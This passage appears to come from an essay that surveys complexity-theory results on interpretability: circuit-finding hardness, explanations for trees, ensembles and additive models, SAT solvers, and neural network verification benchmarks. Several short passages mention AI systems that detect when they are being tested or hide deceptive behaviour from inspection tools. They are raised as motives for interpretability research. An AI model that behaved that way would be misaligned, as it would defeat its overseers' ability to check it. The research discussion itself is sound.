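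On the input 1, every neuron in the full network is active. A sufficient circuit must keep enough edge neurons to activate the output, along with the node neurons that those edge neurons depend on. It needs the fewest neurons when the chosen edges share as many nodes as possible. *k* node neurons are therefore enough exactly when the graph contains a clique of *k* nodes.

Suppose *k* is 3 and the graph has four nodes, A, B, C and D. If the edges are AB, AC, BC and CD, then A, B and C form a clique. The three edge neurons of this triangle, its three node neurons, and the input and output neurons make a sufficient circuit of eight. If the edges instead form a square with no diagonals, any three edges touch all four nodes, so the smallest sufficient circuit has nine neurons. A fast algorithm for finding the smallest circuit would therefore solve Clique quickly.

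The network in this proof only copies its one input to its output, provided the graph has at least *k*(*k* − 1)/2 edges. So a person may know exactly what a network does and still have no fast way to find the smallest part of it that does the same thing.

Several restrictions do not help, because the network built in the proof already meets them. It always has four layers, one input, one output and connection weights of 0 or 1. Its largest bias and the size of the requested circuit depend only on *k*. Clique is W[1]-hard when *k* is the small parameter, so finding the circuit is W[1]-hard even when all of these quantities are small at once. For the other hard queries in the table, the small quantities vary slightly but always include the network's depth, the number of outputs, the largest weight and the number of neurons to be found or removed.

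The circuit hypothesis is the idea that networks implement their abilities in small subnetworks, called circuits. If it is true, circuits are worth looking for, but they may still be hard to find. There are about 2.8 × 10^53 ways to choose ten neurons from a million. Assuming the standard conjecture about W[1], the theorem implies that no general search method can limit the exponential part of the work to the size of the circuit, which is ten in this example.

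A similar construction shows that ablation is hard. Each node of the graph gets a neuron that blocks the node's signal, so the full network outputs 0. Removing a blocking neuron lets one signal through, and the output changes only if enough edges have a signal at both ends. With at most *k* removals, this happens only if the *k* unblocked nodes form a clique. Testing one combination of removals takes one run of the network, but removing the blocking neurons one at a time doesn't show which combination will work.

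For global sufficient circuits, the proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a few terms of an always-true logical formula are enough to keep it always true. In "*x* or not *x* or *y*", for example, the first two terms are enough. The network has neurons for each term, and another neuron switches all the terms off unless the circuit keeps every neuron that reads the variables, so the only real choice is which terms to keep. In the game between Verifier and Falsifier, Verifier chooses the terms and Falsifier looks for an input that makes all of them false. This is why the problem is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy and not just NP-hard.

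### Settling for a circuit that is nearly the smallest

Adolfi and colleagues proved in 2024 that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always find a sufficient circuit that has at most a fixed number of neurons more than the smallest one. Suppose an algorithm never included more than five unnecessary neurons. We could put six copies of the part of the network that encodes the graph into a larger network, and connect them so that the output needs all six. With at most five unnecessary neurons among six copies, at least one copy would have none, and that copy would be an exact answer to the original problem.

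The results on guaranteeing a circuit within a fixed multiple of the smallest size depend on the type of circuit. For sufficient circuits, the theorems rule out algorithms that can get arbitrarily close to the smallest size given more running time, but they do not rule out a guarantee of, say, at most twice the smallest size. For necessary and patched circuits, the theorems under standard conjectures rule out a guarantee of any constant multiple.

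Adolfi and colleagues also considered algorithms that occasionally fail. Under standard conjectures, no algorithm that is always fast can answer the hard queries correctly with high probability on every instance. A fast algorithm also cannot limit its errors to a small number of instances of each size, although, as with other NP-hard problems, it might still be right on nearly all of them.

### Queries with fast algorithms

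Finding concept neurons is easy because an algorithm can judge each neuron separately. It runs the network on every example, records the activity of all the neurons, and lists those that reach the threshold on exactly the right examples. With 1,000 examples, this takes 1,000 runs, however many neurons there are. A listed neuron might have no effect on the output, but a researcher can check this quickly by silencing each one in turn and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

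Robustness is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of suspects. An algorithm can try removing every group of up to *k* suspects and run the network each time. With 20 suspects there are about a million groups, which is feasible for many networks. With 40 there are about a trillion. The size of the rest of the network affects only how long each run takes. A researcher with a short list of suspects could use this to check whether a circuit-finding method has overlooked neurons that matter.

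Checking all possible inputs this way is practical only if the network also has few inputs. With ten yes-or-no inputs and 20 suspects, it takes about a billion runs. With 784 pixels, it is infeasible. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether a short list of suspects would be enough on its own, but a simple example shows that it would not be, unless P = NP. Suppose a network computes a logical formula and passes the result to the output through a single neuron, which is the only suspect. Without that neuron, the network always outputs 0. The network is therefore robust exactly when the formula is never true, and checking that is coNP-complete.

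### A circuit with nothing to spare

Finding a subset-minimal circuit, which may be large but has no superfluous parts, seems like a more modest goal than finding the smallest circuit. But finding one is NP-hard if the researcher also limits its size. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether a fast algorithm exists without that limit.

The greedy algorithm for decision trees can fail to find a subset-minimal circuit when it is used to remove neurons one at a time as long as the output stays the same. In the five-neuron network above, it removes nothing, because removing any one neuron changes the output. Yet removing *a*, *b* and *d* together leaves *c* and *e*, which are sufficient. The algorithm failed on trees in the same way when explanations allowed exceptions. To be sure that a circuit is subset-minimal, an algorithm might have to test every group of its neurons, and the number of groups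 grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

Counting all the subset-minimal circuits is #P-hard even without a size limit, but this doesn't settle the question, because finding one solution can be much easier than counting them all. Adolfi and colleagues also list these questions as open:

- whether there are fast algorithms for concept neurons and quasi-minimal circuits when the answer must hold for all possible inputs
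- how well a fast algorithm can approximate the smallest subset-minimal circuit
- whether a fast algorithm can estimate, to within a fixed factor, how many neurons a network can lose before its output changes.

### Quasi-minimal circuits

A circuit is quasi-minimal if it has at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. Adolfi and colleagues call this neuron a breaking point. A fast algorithm can always find a quasi-minimal circuit for a known input.

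The algorithm puts all the neurons in some order. If they were removed one at a time in that order, the network would give the right output at the start, when it is complete, and fail at the end, when nothing is left. At some point, then, removing a single neuron must turn a working circuit into a failing one. The algorithm's answer is the circuit just before that removal, with that neuron as its breaking point.

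The algorithm finds this neuron by binary search. It first tests the circuit that remains after half of the removals. If this circuit works, a switch from working to failing must occur in the second half of the removals. If it fails, a switch must occur in the first half. The algorithm repeats the test within that half until only one removal is left. Each test halves the range, so a network with a million neurons needs about 20 tests. If the circuit has to work on 100 known inputs, each test takes up to 100 runs, and the whole search takes up to about 2,000.

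The search succeeds even if the output switches back and forth several times. Suppose we remove the five neurons of the earlier example in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*. The circuit works at first, fails without *a*, works again without *a* and *b*, and always fails once *c* is also removed. The algorithm tests the circuit after two removals, when it works, and then after three, when it fails. It returns *c*, *d* and *e*, with *c* as the breaking point. This is one neuron more than necessary, because *d* does nothing here.

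A different removal order can give a much worse result. If the order is *a*, *d*, *b*, *c*, *e*, the circuit fails after two removals and after one. The algorithm therefore returns the whole network, with *a* as its breaking point. This answer is valid, but we learn almost nothing from it, because the circuit is as large as possible and its only guaranteed breaking point, *a*, is not in the smallest circuit.

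In a large network, a quasi-minimal circuit might similarly contain all but a few of a million neurons, and only one of them is guaranteed to matter. To make small circuits more likely, Adolfi and colleagues suggest using a heuristic to choose the order in which neurons are removed. For instance, a researcher could use gradients to estimate how much a small change in each neuron would affect the output, then remove the neurons with the least effect first. This may work well, but the theorem does not guarantee that the resulting circuit will be small.

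The breaking point is also of limited use for control, because removing it breaks the circuit but may not break the full network, which can contain backups. For example, in the majority model on (1,1,1), a circuit with a single hidden neuron is sufficient, and that neuron is its breaking point. If we remove that neuron from the full network, the other two hidden neurons still produce the output 1.

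The same search works for patching if the algorithm starts with no neurons patched, when the output has not transferred. Patching all the neurons does transfer it, so the algorithm looks for a neuron whose patching completes the transfer. It returns a set of patched neurons that transfers the output to all the known inputs, and identifies one neuron that the set needs to do so.

The search is harder to extend to all possible inputs. The number of tests would stay the same, but each test would have to establish that a circuit agrees with the network on every input, which is itself a coNP-complete problem. This does not prove that the global query is hard, since another method may solve it, and Adolfi and colleagues leave the question open.

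The binary search can skip nearly all of a network's possible circuits because it can stop at any switch from a working circuit to a failing one. No such shortcut can find the smallest circuit in every network unless P = NP.

### From perceptrons to transformers

All of these results are about multi-layer perceptrons, with each neuron treated as a separate component. Current language models are transformers, which alternate perceptron blocks with attention layers that move information between positions in a text. Adolfi and colleagues do not analyse attention or prove a separate theorem about transformers. They argue that their results bear on transformers because anyone who searches for circuits among the neurons of the perceptron blocks faces the same kind of problem. This is reasonable as a claim about the worst case, since a method that works for all transformers would also have to handle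 perceptron blocks as difficult as those in the proofs.

People who study language models often search for circuits made of components larger than single neurons, such as attention heads or whole blocks. Adolfi and colleagues prefer single neurons because they think these reflect the network's computations better. Larger components make the search easier if there are few enough of them. A researcher could test all of the roughly one million subsets of 20 components, but 100 components have about 10^30 subsets, which is far too many to test. The binary search for quasi-minimal circuits works for components of any kind, because it only requires a way to remove them and run what is left.

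The hard queries also require the circuit's yes-or-no outputs to match the full model's exactly. A language model gives a probability for each possible next word, and a researcher may be satisfied with a circuit whose probabilities are close to those of the full model. Adolfi and colleagues suggest studying this tolerance in future work. They expect that continuous outputs alone may not make the queries easier, and they note that the effect varies between problems. Choosing the best values under linear constraints takes polynomial time if the values can be fractions, but is NP-hard if each must be 0 or 1. Their inapproximability theorems limit how close to the smallest possible size a circuit can be guaranteed to be, but leave open how much easier the search becomes when the circuit's output only has to be approximately right.

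## Do these formal problems capture what interpretability researchers want to know?

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted the 2020 paper by Barceló and colleagues and published the reviews. The reviewers found no errors in the theorems, but some doubted that the theorems were about interpretability. One complained that the paper links interpretability to complexity by definition and never analyses whether the definition is adequate. This reviewer considered interpretability inherently subjective and would have preferred a study that looked for a correlation between interpretability and complexity instead of assuming one. The authors' reply changed the reviewer's view only slightly. Another reviewer asked why a sufficient reason would need to be the smallest one.

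Similar doubts apply to the circuit results. Adolfi and colleagues generate many of their queries from a template, by varying whether the circuit must work for known inputs or for all inputs, whether its size is limited, and whether it may contain superfluous neurons. A family of problems this broad was likely to include at least one hard problem. The number of hard queries therefore matters less than whether researchers need the answers to any of them.

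Critics who say theorists study the wrong problems could mean that explanations need not be the smallest possible, that human understanding is different from computing time, or that researchers want a few broad facts about a network rather than a complete account. These objections need separate answers because one may apply to a theorem when the others don't.

### Does an explanation have to be the smallest one?

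Barceló and colleagues prefer small sufficient reasons because a reason that mentions fewer features is more informative about the decision. If the values of two features determine the decision, we learn that the other features could not have changed it. This preference is sensible, but it can make a readable model look hard to explain.

The reviewer who questioned it gave the example of a monotone DNF, a rule made of ANDs joined by ORs, with no negations. Suppose a clinic refers patients who have a fever and a cough, a fever and a rash, or a cough and a rash. This rule is easy to read and makes referrals easy to explain. The smallest reason for a referral is the shortest listed combination of symptoms that the patient has.

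Explaining why the clinic did not refer someone is harder. For a patient with none of the symptoms, a sufficient reason is a set of absent symptoms that rules out every combination on the list. The absence of both fever and cough is enough, but the absence of any one symptom is not. With hundreds of symptoms and a long list of pairs, finding the smallest such set is the Vertex Cover problem, with symptoms as nodes and pairs as edges, so it is NP-hard.

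The problem becomes easy if we no longer insist on the smallest reason. To check whether some absences are sufficient, we can assume that the patient has every other symptom and apply the rule. The greedy algorithm for decision trees then finds a subset-minimal reason in polynomial time. For a list of pairs, the simple approximation algorithm for Vertex Cover also finds a reason at most twice as long as the shortest.

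For neural networks, even checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete, and finding a subset-minimal one remains hard. If a network encodes a logical formula and outputs 0 when every feature is 0, the empty set is a sufficient reason for that output exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. In that case it is also the only subset-minimal reason, so an algorithm that always found a subset-minimal reason quickly could also solve SAT quickly.

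The complaint is stronger against the circuit results. Adolfi and colleagues anticipate this kind of criticism and reply that their queries formalize criteria circuit researchers already use, including faithfulness and minimality. But their minimal circuits are subset-minimal, and their proof that finding one is hard applies only when its size is also limited. A researcher may want a circuit without superfluous parts and not mind if a smaller one exists elsewhere in the network. Nobody has proved that finding such a circuit is hard for known inputs, but nobody has found a fast algorithm for it either, and quasi-minimal circuits are a much weaker substitute.

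### Does complexity measure interpretability?

Barceló and colleagues defend their definition by pointing out that it mostly agrees with common beliefs about trees, linear models and neural networks. They describe their paper as a study of how a formal notion correlates with folk wisdom about a subjective concept.

This agreement is weak evidence for the definition, because almost any query would have produced it. A neural network can compute the same function as a decision tree, a linear model or a logical circuit without being much larger, so a query that is hard for one of those is also hard for networks. For example, an algorithm can quickly determine by counting whether a decision tree outputs 1 on an odd number of inputs, but this is hard for a neural network under standard assumptions. By the definition, trees are therefore more interpretable than networks with respect to this query,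 although nobody would regard the answer as an explanation. One of the NeurIPS reviewers similarly found it unsurprising that the problems were harder for networks.

Models that people consider interpretable, but that turn out to be hard to explain, are a better test. Two papers from 2025 contain several.

### Ensembles

An ensemble, such as a random forest of decision trees, combines the outputs of several models by a vote. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) adopted the complexity-based definition and asked how much harder an ensemble is to explain than the models in it. They distinguished this computational notion of interpretability from the more common one, which concerns human understanding.

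They also added a query about Shapley values, a popular way to divide the credit for a prediction among the features. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's expected output when we learn that feature's value, taken over every order in which we could learn the features. The table shows their results and earlier ones. "Several trees" means any fixed number of trees.

| Query | One tree | Several trees | One linear model | Several linear models |
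|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | P | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a counterfactual with at most *k* changes? | P | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most *k* features? | NP-complete | NP-hard | P | Sigma-2-p-complete |
| How many completions give output 1? | P | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| What is a feature's Shapley value? | P | P | #P-complete | #P-hard |

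Two linear models are enough to make the first two queries in the last column hard, and five are enough for the third. To see how this happens, suppose four yes-or-no features are worth 3, 5, 8 and 9 points. One model outputs 1 if the total is at least 12, and the other outputs 1 if the total is at most 12. If the ensemble outputs 1 only when both models do, it outputs 1 exactly when the total is 12, which happens only when the first and last features are present and the other two are absent. If we replace 12 with 10 in both models, the ensemble always outputs 0, because no combination of features totals 10. In general, deciding whether any combination adds up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

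This ensemble is hard to explain in the formal sense, but a person can describe it in one sentence by saying that the points must add up to exactly 12. When there are hundreds of features, though, the person has no quick way to find which combinations add up to 12.

Explanations for ensembles of trees are easier to compute when there are few trees. Each input ends at one leaf in every tree, so an algorithm can check every combination of one leaf per tree. Three trees with 1,000 leaves each have a billion combinations, which a computer can manage. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have about 2 × 10^90. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when interpretability is a priority. This is good advice when an algorithm will produce the explanations, but a person would not necessarily understand the three large trees better, since they have 3,000 leaves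 in total and the hundred small ones have 800.

### Additive models

A generalized additive model computes a separate function of each feature and adds up the results:

f(x) = β0 + β1 f1(x1) + … + βn fn(xn).

For a yes-or-no decision, the model outputs 1 when the total is at least 0. People consider these models interpretable because they can plot each function as a curve and see, for example, how a loan applicant's score changes with income. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) investigated whether the explanations are also easy to compute.

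The difficulty of finding the smallest counterfactual depends heavily on what values the features can take. If each feature has a small, fixed set of possible values, an algorithm can evaluate every curve at every value. It can then rank the features by how far each one could move the total, and change the top-ranked features until the decision flips. This takes polynomial time for any kind of curve. With continuous features, the problem can still be solved in polynomial time if the curves are splines, which are smooth curves made by joining simple polynomials. But it is NP-complete if the features are continuous and a neural network computes each curve.

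The hard part is finding the highest and lowest points of a single curve. The proof uses different regions of one feature's range to represent different assignments to many yes-or-no variables. With 30 variables, the curve needs about a billion regions, and the one that matters could be too narrow to see on a plot. Someone looking at the plot would think they understood the model but might be wrong about some inputs. If the curve had no such narrow regions, the plot would be adequate.

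Other results depend on details that seem to have little to do with how readable a model is. Shapley values take polynomial time to compute for a spline model that outputs a number, but they are #P-complete if the model makes a decision by comparing that number with a threshold. Checking whether a feature ever affects the decision is coNP-complete when the features have a few possible values, but takes polynomial time for spline models with continuous features. Bassan and colleagues also show that practitioners can avoid some of the hard cases by dividing a feature's range into a few bands or rounding the model's coefficients. If a lender records income in bands instead of to the nearest penny, the model's curve for income looks much the same to a reader, but some explanations become much easier to compute.

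### A discovery or a counterexample?

Both 2025 papers present results like these as surprising discoveries about the models, and they are, as claims about particular queries. A lender who chose an additive model because it is "interpretable" might assume that software could always find the smallest change that would get an applicant approved. If neural networks compute the curves and the features are continuous, no fast algorithm can guarantee this unless P = NP, and the lender could not have learned that by looking at the plots.

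The results are also evidence against the definition. If its agreement with common beliefs about trees and networks counts in its favour, its disagreement with common beliefs about additive models and small ensembles must count against it. Otherwise no result could show that the definition was wrong. A fairer test would be to ask people to answer the queries for different kinds of model and see whether their speed and accuracy follow the complexity classes. Neither Barceló and colleagues' paper nor the 2025 papers include such an experiment.

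A better argument for taking complexity seriously does not need the definition. People can only understand an explanation after someone has found it, and there is no reason to think that people can solve NP-hard problems faster than computers. So if a query is intractable, no explanation tool can be guaranteed to answer it efficiently for every model, however readable the answers would be. Even with an efficient algorithm, though, people might not understand the answers.

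I would therefore not treat the theorems as a ranking of models by interpretability. Barceló and colleagues come close to this position. They acknowledge that most definitions of interpretability refer to human judgment and that their comparisons depend on which queries they pick, and they call for a more general approach that does not rely on specific queries. The complaint about human understanding is a sound objection to their definition of interpretability, but each theorem still holds for the query it concerns.

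### Looking for broad facts

Many researchers don't want a complete explanation of any decision. Anyone can predict that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess, will beat an amateur, even though nobody can predict its moves without running it or something like it. If a researcher found that an unfamiliar network searches through possible moves and gives high scores to winning positions, they could guess that it plays well without seeing it play. Someone worried about the safety of an AI system might similarly want to know whether it contains a component that detects when the system is being tested, and whether the system's behaviour depends on that component.

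Some pessimists about interpretability doubt that studying a network's internal details can help us predict even its broad behavior. They argue that large AI systems are probably computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no faster way to predict what they will do than to run them in their actual environment. This conjecture is unproven for neural networks, and it mainly concerns detailed predictions. Broad predictions can be possible without the details, as when we predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. The pessimists accept this, but expect such predictions to come from simple models of the whole system and not from the study of circuits. Whether studying circuits can also help is an empirical question that irreducibility alone does not settle.

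The hardness theorems do not settle the question either, and some of the positive results are encouraging. For example, researchers could use the fast search for concept neurons to look for a neuron that separates test inputs from normal ones. If the search finds nothing, the network might still represent the difference across several neurons, so a failed search does not prove that the network has no test detector.

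Adolfi and colleagues would probably welcome this kind of work. They write that intractability "should not paralyze efforts to interpret neural network models", and they recommend designing queries for particular uses. They also suggest more abstract queries that describe parts of a network in terms of algorithms a person can follow, such as looking up a stored value by its key. This is a reasonable response to the criticism that they chose the wrong problems, but they also accept part of that criticism by making it, since their theorems are about sets of neurons and not about such descriptions.

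Of the three complaints, the one about broad facts most limits what the theorems mean for interpretability research, but it holds only for facts that allow exceptions. "This network usually plays well" is such a fact, and a researcher can test it by sampling games. "This network never reveals a password" is just as broad but allows no exceptions, and checking it for every possible input is coNP-complete for networks in general.

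Looking inside a network can still help with facts of the second kind. Suppose a single neuron takes 40 yes-or-no features as input and outputs 1 for only one of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible inputs. Testing a million random inputs would almost certainly miss it. But the neuron can give weight 1 to each feature that must be 1 and weight −1 to each feature that must be 0, with a threshold that only the right combination reaches. Someone could then read that input off the 40 weights. If a network instead encodes a difficult logical formula, reading its weights may reveal the formula without revealing whether any input satisfies it. A method that could always certify that a network never gives a particular output would have to determine whether such formulas can be satisfied, even if it produced nothing we would call an explanation.

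## Does worst-case hardness tell us anything about trained networks?

The networks in hardness proofs are built by hand rather than trained. To prove that small circuits are hard to find, Adolfi and colleagues choose every weight so that the network encodes a graph, and other theorists encode logical formulas in much the same way. Training instead starts from random weights and adjusts them over many steps to reduce the network's errors on data. Interpretability researchers only need methods that work on trained networks, which could all be easy to explain even if the hand-built ones are not.

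### Learned networks as a special class

Vaintrob (2025), in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, makes this objection in reply to sceptics who argue from cryptography that a network can always be complicated enough to defeat any tool for understanding it. He thinks their claim is basically true, and that a network the size of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could in principle contain deceptive behaviour that no AI system small enough to fit in the universe could find. But he denies that training produces such networks. He expects learned algorithms to be "not-maximally-cryptographic", a term he admits is vague, because they belong to the special class of algorithms that a network can learn.

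He compares networks with software. No method can prove interesting facts about every possible program, yet engineers have verified important programs, including operating-system kernels. The comparison is weaker than it looks because programmers usually write verified software with the proof in mind and divide it into parts with documented purposes, while nobody designs the inside of a trained network that way.

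Vaintrob also argues that researchers may not need to understand networks neuron by neuron. An engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand without studying the crystals in its steel, because the crystals affect the bridge only through a few large-scale quantities. If networks are similar, only a few broad behaviours might be active each time a language model produces a word, and checking those for deception could take little effort. He claims only that this is plausible enough to refute the view that interpretability cannot work, not that it is likely. No hardness theorem rules it out, so the argument succeeds on those terms, but it gives researchers little guidance about which methods will work.

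To test whether learned algorithms are special, researchers need to measure how complex they are. Vaintrob wrote that singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn, already provides fairly robust measurements. A commenter asked for evidence that the theory's main measure rises with the complexity of the algorithm inside a network, and doubted that anyone understands a network well enough to say how complex its algorithm is. Vaintrob pointed to networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic), where the measure closely matched the known complexity, and to a paper that tests the method of estimating it. The commenter replied that the large models in that paper were all linear, which makes them much simpler than the networks people use. The evidence that training produces unusually simple algorithms therefore comes mostly from small cases.

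### The precedent of satisfiability

Although satisfiability (SAT) is NP-complete, engineers routinely solve large instances of it, some with millions of variables, when they check chip designs and software. Trying every assignment would be hopeless, but modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. When a partial assignment leads to a contradiction, the solver adds a clause that rules out the combination of values that caused it.

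Suppose a formula contains the clauses "not *a* or *b*", "not *b* or *c*" and "not *b* or not *c*", along with thousands of others. The solver tries setting *a* to true. The first clause then forces *b* to be true, the second forces *c* to be true, and the third forces *c* to be false. The solver traces this contradiction back to *b* and adds the clause "not *b*", which rules out half of all possible assignments, however many other variables there are.

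Formulas from industry seem to contain many short chains of this kind, though researchers cannot fully explain why solvers do so well on them. The same solvers fail on other formulas that are a tiny fraction of the size. One example, with 420 variables, encodes the claim that 21 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only 20. A person sees at once that this is impossible. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that, for formulas of this type, any refutation using the kind of reasoning these solvers rely on must grow exponentially with the number of holes. So we cannot reliably judge how difficult an instance is from its size or from how simple it looks to a person.

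The history of SAT shows that an NP-completeness proof alone is a poor reason to give up on a problem. But the success of SAT solvers doesn't mean that circuit-finding heuristics work equally well, because SAT solvers' answers can be checked. A satisfying assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable, and many solvers can also output a proof that a formula is unsatisfiable, which a separate program can check. A heuristic that returns a circuit of 200 neurons usually provides no evidence about whether a circuit of 50 would have been enough. Researchers know how often SAT solvers succeed on industrial formulas, but they can't know how often a heuristic finds the smallest circuit unless they have another way to determine that circuit's size.

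### The precedent of verification

Neural network verification is a closer precedent because its instances include trained networks. The task is to prove that a network's output satisfies a property for every input in a continuous region, such as every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph at each pixel. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) credits a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues with proving that verification is NP-hard. For ReLU networks, finding an input that violates the property is NP-complete, and proving that none exists is coNP-complete.

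Most verifiers start by calculating bounds on the values each neuron can take. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(*x* − *y*), where *x* is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *y* is between 0.1 and 0.3. The difference is between 0.1 and 0.5, so the ReLU never changes it. Such a neuron is called stable, and the verifier can treat it as linear. If *y* is between 0.3 and 0.5 instead, the difference can be positive or negative, and the neuron is unstable. When the bounds are too loose to settle whether the property holds, the verifier picks an unstable neuron, splits the problem into the positive and negative cases, and calculates tighter bounds for each. In the worst case it has to check every combination of cases, about 2 × 10^90 for 300 unstable neurons.

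Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools each solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement, and developers have had years to tune their tools to this benchmark.

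The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or about 94%. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Networks that encode SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 | 100 |
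| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 18 |

The overall figure of 94% is hard to interpret as a success rate for typical problems. Some benchmark designers removed the problems that simple methods could solve, which lowers the figure. But a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple, which looks for violations and calculates bounds without splitting into cases, solved 1,551 problems, so many of the remaining problems were easy.

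Progress from year to year is also hard to measure. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes a contest with eight teams and 16 benchmarks in its main track. The 2026 contest had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks. These numbers show that interest is growing, but the two contests used different sets of problems. The 2026 organizers suggest adding benchmarks designed for comparing results across years.

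### Puzzles that were easy and trained networks that were not

One benchmark in the 2026 competition consists of networks much like those in the hardness proofs. Its designer generated 100 random SAT formulas with known answers and encoded each one in a network with a single hidden layer. Four tools solved all 100. In the same competition, tools ran out of time on many problems about trained image classifiers.

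The hardest of these came from one of the organizers, who trained six classifiers with a method intended to make their robustness provable. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 checks did not finish. For one pair of classifiers, making the network wider raised the share of unfinished checks from 6.6% to 14.3%. For another pair, trained to withstand larger changes to the image, the share was about 1.3% at both widths. The organizer entered a sample of 60 problems in the competition, including some that had already timed out, and the best tool solved 38.

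The objection is wrong if it means that artificial networks are always hard to verify and trained ones always easy. But this comparison doesn't show that training makes networks harder to verify, because the encoded formulas have at most 100 variables, which is small for a modern SAT solver, while the classifiers take thousands of pixel values as input. A fairer test would compare trained and artificial networks of the same size on the same kind of property.

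### How far verifiers are from language models

The largest network in the table, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their largest models, but Kimi K2, a 2025 language model with public weights, has about a trillion. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the vision transformers in the table, which are closer to language models in design.

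One tool, ACT, returned "proved" for all 200 properties of those transformers, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. However, the benchmark's designers had removed most of the problems with a violation, so a faulty verifier that always returned "proved" would get the same score. The organizers also penalized ACT for ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Another benchmark includes image generators of up to 68 million parameters, some of them transformers, but these have only five inputs.

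The properties are also narrower than the ones people would want to prove about a language model. For the vision transformers, each pixel value may change by at most one of its 255 brightness steps. The allowed changes produce more than 10^1,400 digital images, so checking them all is a real achievement, but they look the same to a person. The competition's sentence classifiers receive lists of 30 numbers that a separate language model produces from text, and the verifiers check only these small classifiers, not the language model.

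Verifying a model on all possible texts is a much larger problem than verifying it on small regions. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model, without using its weights, may have to try every text up to the chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. A verifier that uses the weights might avoid trying them all, but only if it finds structure that lets it check many texts at once.

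Some researchers have begun to apply verification to interpretability claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a method that extends a finding about one input to all the inputs near it. On GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, the method gives guaranteed bounds on attention in the first two of twelve layers. It takes about a second per sample for the first layer. The GPT-2 tests used five samples per setting and did not certify the model's final output. Such a guarantee covers more than a test on a single input, but far less than a proof that a circuit is faithful on every possible input.

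### Why theorists start with the worst case

Adolfi and colleagues start with the worst case because it requires no extra assumptions and the alternatives are hard to state. A theorist can't use "a network that someone trained on internet text" as a definition in a proof. They would have to replace it with a mathematical condition, such as weights drawn at random from a bell curve, and a theorem about random weights might not apply to trained ones.

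Worst-case analysis is easier to defend for positive results than for negative ones. An algorithm that works on every network also works on every trained network, so the fast search for quasi-minimal circuits needs no assumptions about training. But even when no fast algorithm works on every network, one may still work on all the networks anyone will ever train.

Adolfi and colleagues write that experiments suggest worst-case analysis captures "a lower bound on real-world complexity". This cannot be literally true for any one query, because trained networks are a subset of all networks, so answering the query for them cannot be harder than the worst case. The claim makes more sense if it means that real interpretability work includes difficulties that the formal queries leave out, such as deciding what to ask.

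They also concede that trained networks might be structured in a way that makes circuits easy to find. For example, if a network contains many small circuits for the same behaviour, a heuristic has a better chance of finding one. They think the evidence so far is against this, because existing heuristics often return circuits that are unfaithful or disagree with one another. But that could also happen if the heuristics were poor, or if the behaviour had no small circuit to find.

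### Which escapes do the theorems rule out?

The parameterized results for circuits show that several small restrictions on the general problem, including limiting it to shallow networks, are not enough to make it easy.

These results cover only the quantities that theorists have tried, however, and in verification a different quantity, the number of unstable neurons, can matter more. A network with only 20 unstable neurons has about a million combinations of cases. The network is linear in each case, so linear programming can quickly determine whether the property holds. The size of the rest of the network affects only how long each case takes. Verification is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in the number of unstable neurons, although it is hard in general, even for networks with one hidden layer.

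Relusplitter, the tool behind another benchmark in the 2026 competition, rewrites a network so that more of its neurons are unstable while its outputs stay the same. This makes properties harder to verify, which shows that the number of unstable neurons matters in practice. Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this may reduce accuracy. The competition's classifiers trained to withstand the larger changes label only about 57% of ordinary test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset on which conventional networks exceed 95%.

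Nobody has identified a comparable quantity for circuits in trained networks. Adolfi and colleagues encourage theorists and experimenters to look for one together. Experiments could suggest which quantities stay small, and theorists could check whether that is enough.

Researchers could also settle for a circuit that is nearly the smallest. The inapproximability theorems rule out several guarantees of this kind, but only guarantees that hold for every network. A solver can still prove how close its answer is to the smallest for a particular network. If it finds a circuit of 120 neurons and proves that no circuit with fewer than 100 exists, its answer is at most 20% larger than the smallest. No theorem rules out getting such a bound for most trained networks.

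### Handing the problem to a solver

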